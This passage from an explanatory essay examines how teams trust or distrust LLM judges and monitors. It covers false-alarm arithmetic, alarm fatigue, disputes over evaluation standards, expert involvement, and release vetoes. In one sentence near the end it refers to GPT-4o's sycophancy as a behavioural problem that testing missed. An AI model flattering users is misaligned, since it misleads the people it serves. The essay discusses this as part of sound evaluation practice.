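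Cutting false alarms makes an alarm much more believable, while catching more regressions hardly helps. A second check also helps, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's, and adding it means missing more regressions. If half of the false alarms recur because the judge repeats its mistake, the share of alarms that are real is 40% instead of 77%. Repeating a standard test after every new score makes false alarms even more common, as in Li's simulations.

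An alarm that is usually false can still be worth investigating. In the original example, the team investigates 3.4 alarms for each regression it finds, so the work is worthwhile if catching a regression is worth more than the effort of 3.4 investigations. The absence of an alarm is also informative, because only one of the 86.5 runs without an alarm contains a regression.

If the software automatically undid each change that set off an alarm, it would undo 9.5 sound changes for every 4 bad ones. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports direct evidence of a similar problem in systems that revise their own work. When most of a judge's reports are wrong, automatic revision can leave a system worse off than no revision would, and the damage appears to grow with the degree of automation. The paper recommends checking repairs with something other than the judge or the model that responds to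 it.

### How people respond to an unreliable judge

In hospitals, alarm fatigue is when staff stop responding to monitors that sound too often. Software engineers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code, so people learn to rerun a failed test without reading it. Both are analogies for an unreliable judge, and the second is imperfect because rerunning a flaky test reveals that it is unreliable, whereas a biased judge may give the same wrong verdict every time.

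Teams may distrust the wrong judges, because inconsistency is easier to see than a consistent bias. In interviews reported in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a practitioner who tests models for harmful behaviour said of an inconsistent judge that "even if it is accurate, it cannot be trusted". A judge that always prefers long answers looks dependable, but it does more harm in training than an inconsistent one.

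In psychology, algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The direct evidence on model judgements does not show that people generally react this way. Annotators in a study by Schroeder and colleagues readily followed a model, and a smaller study found both excessive trust and complete distrust.

In *Evalet*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with experience of language-model projects to imagine working at a start-up and to review a judge's assessments of horror stories and advertisements that GPT-4o-mini had written. In one condition, participants saw an overall score and a justification for each text. One participant moved on whenever a text scored 100% and the summary seemed sensible. Another did not trust the judge's justifications, so did not read them. Seven of the ten used the scores to choose which texts to read, often picking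 those with 0% or 100%, whether or not they trusted the judge.

People who read only the outputs with extreme scores will miss errors among those with middling scores. A judge can also influence people who claim to ignore it, because its scores still determine which outputs they read.

None of these studies followed a team before and after a judge made a serious mistake, so we don't know how many false alarms a team will tolerate, or whether confidence returns after someone fixes the judge. Distrust of automated measures is older than model judges. van der Maden and colleagues cite a survey, conducted before the boom in language models, in which 71% of respondents trusted manual inspection more than automated approaches. The survey's 61 participants worked on text generation and were mostly academics.

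### Disputes over whose standard counts

Some disputes about a score are about what it should measure. Ten of the participants van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had struggled to agree on the aims of evaluation. One called a meeting to clarify terms and found that designers and product managers were discussing users' experience while the AI engineers meant something quite different. The group settled on groundedness, partly because people objected to it least. Even a judge that measured groundedness perfectly might not measure the user experience that the designers cared about.

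*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from one team. For 12 weeks in 2025, a researcher worked alongside three developers at a US university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers wanted a judge that would apply the standards of the university's teaching consultants, so they invited the consultants to workshops to revise the judge's criteria.

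The consultants disagreed with some of the judge's scores and tried to fix them by rewording the criteria and adjusting the scales. They could not see how each edit affected the scores, so they made only minor edits. Some also found it hard to remember that their task was to assess the criteria rather than the chatbot.

The developers next asked the experts to rate chatbot conversations themselves, for comparison with the judge. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating, believing they had learned in the workshops how the experts would apply the criteria. They then adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the ratings by experts and developers. The developers thus took on some of the experts' authority over the standard, though nobody had explicitly decided that they should.

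The technical lead still doubted the judge, describing its scores as inconsistent and, without justifications, "kind of a black box". The team also used the scores to decide which criteria mattered. If nearly all scores on a criterion were perfect, the developers considered dropping it and looked for one that separated their chatbot from a rival model. But scores can be perfect because the judge is lenient, or because both models meet an essential requirement. Choosing criteria because they show a difference also favours differences that arose by chance.

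The study covers one small university team, which included the researcher. A company with a dedicated evaluation group might behave differently. But the study shows how a score that appears to carry expert authority can end up based on developers' guesses about what experts would say.

### What might restore trust

Practitioners often recommend that teams read outputs together. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide by a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, describes how Honeycomb's expert and the judge reached more than 90% agreement after three rounds of comparing critiques. Reading the judge's reasons also helped the expert notice that he had treated some borderline cases inconsistently. The guide concludes that most of the value comes from looking carefully at the data, and that building a judge is a way to get people to do it. *An LLM-as-Judge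 Won't Save The Product* likewise argues that an automated judge cannot make up for a team that neglects its outputs and customer feedback.

Both sources are first-hand accounts without a comparison group. A judge tuned to one person's critiques would also be expected to agree closely with that person, so high agreement does not show that users would agree with the judge too.

The closest thing to a test is the other half of the experiment by Kim and colleagues, though the participants worked alone. The judge marked individual passages, described what each one did and rated it, instead of giving an overall score. Participants found an average of 3.4 problems with the judge's assessments, compared with 2.3 when they saw only overall scores. They were also more confident that they could fix the faults they found in the texts (5.1 out of 7, compared with 3.0).

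The passage view did not clearly help participants find more faults in the texts, and some lost sight of how a whole text worked. It also did not consistently make the judge easier to correct. With ten participants and no independent list of the judge's errors, the study shows that detailed verdicts can help people question a judge, but not that they help teams make better decisions.

A second recommendation is to name an owner. The guide to judges gives this role to the principal domain expert and warns developers against acting as that expert themselves, as developers at the university did. The expert can settle disputes about what counts as good, but someone must also maintain the judge's prompt and software, and someone must decide on releases. If these are different people, the team needs to agree beforehand what a bad score will lead to. The team with the groundedness score had no such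 agreement. None of these studies compared teams with and without a named owner.

Publishing a judge's error rates would let people match their trust to its record. One of the red-teaming practitioners called for strict testing of judges before use, and *Project Kaleidoscope* includes a judge in its overall score only if the judge's agreement with human labels reaches a set threshold. Neither source tests whether seeing error rates changes how people use a score.

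For a monitor, the most useful figure to publish is probably the share of recent alarms that proved real, because people need to know how likely a new alarm is to be real. The figure is imprecise at first. If 4 of the first 13 alarms were real, the long-run share could be between about 9% and 61%. Someone also has to investigate every alarm or a random sample, because the published share will be too high if people investigate only the alarms they already believe.

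Finally, a team can give named people the right to overrule the score and keep a record of when they use it. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative grounds is one such policy, but the company published its two accounts too soon after the event to show whether it works. Those people should also be able to approve a version that the score rejects, since automatic gates can reject better versions, as Han and Kim found with prompts.

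Giving uneasy testers an absolute veto could block many more sound releases than bad ones. Suppose 5 in 100 releases have a serious behavioural problem, and testers object to 60% of those and to 15% of sound releases. They would block 3 bad releases and about 14 sound ones. It is often better to quickly test the specific concern, which for GPT-4o would have meant testing for sycophancy. Teams should record the objection, the scores at the time, who decided and what happened afterwards. A team that blocks a release outright never learns whether the objection was right, but a trial with volunteers, like the one OpenAI now plans for some updates, can show this before most users are affected.
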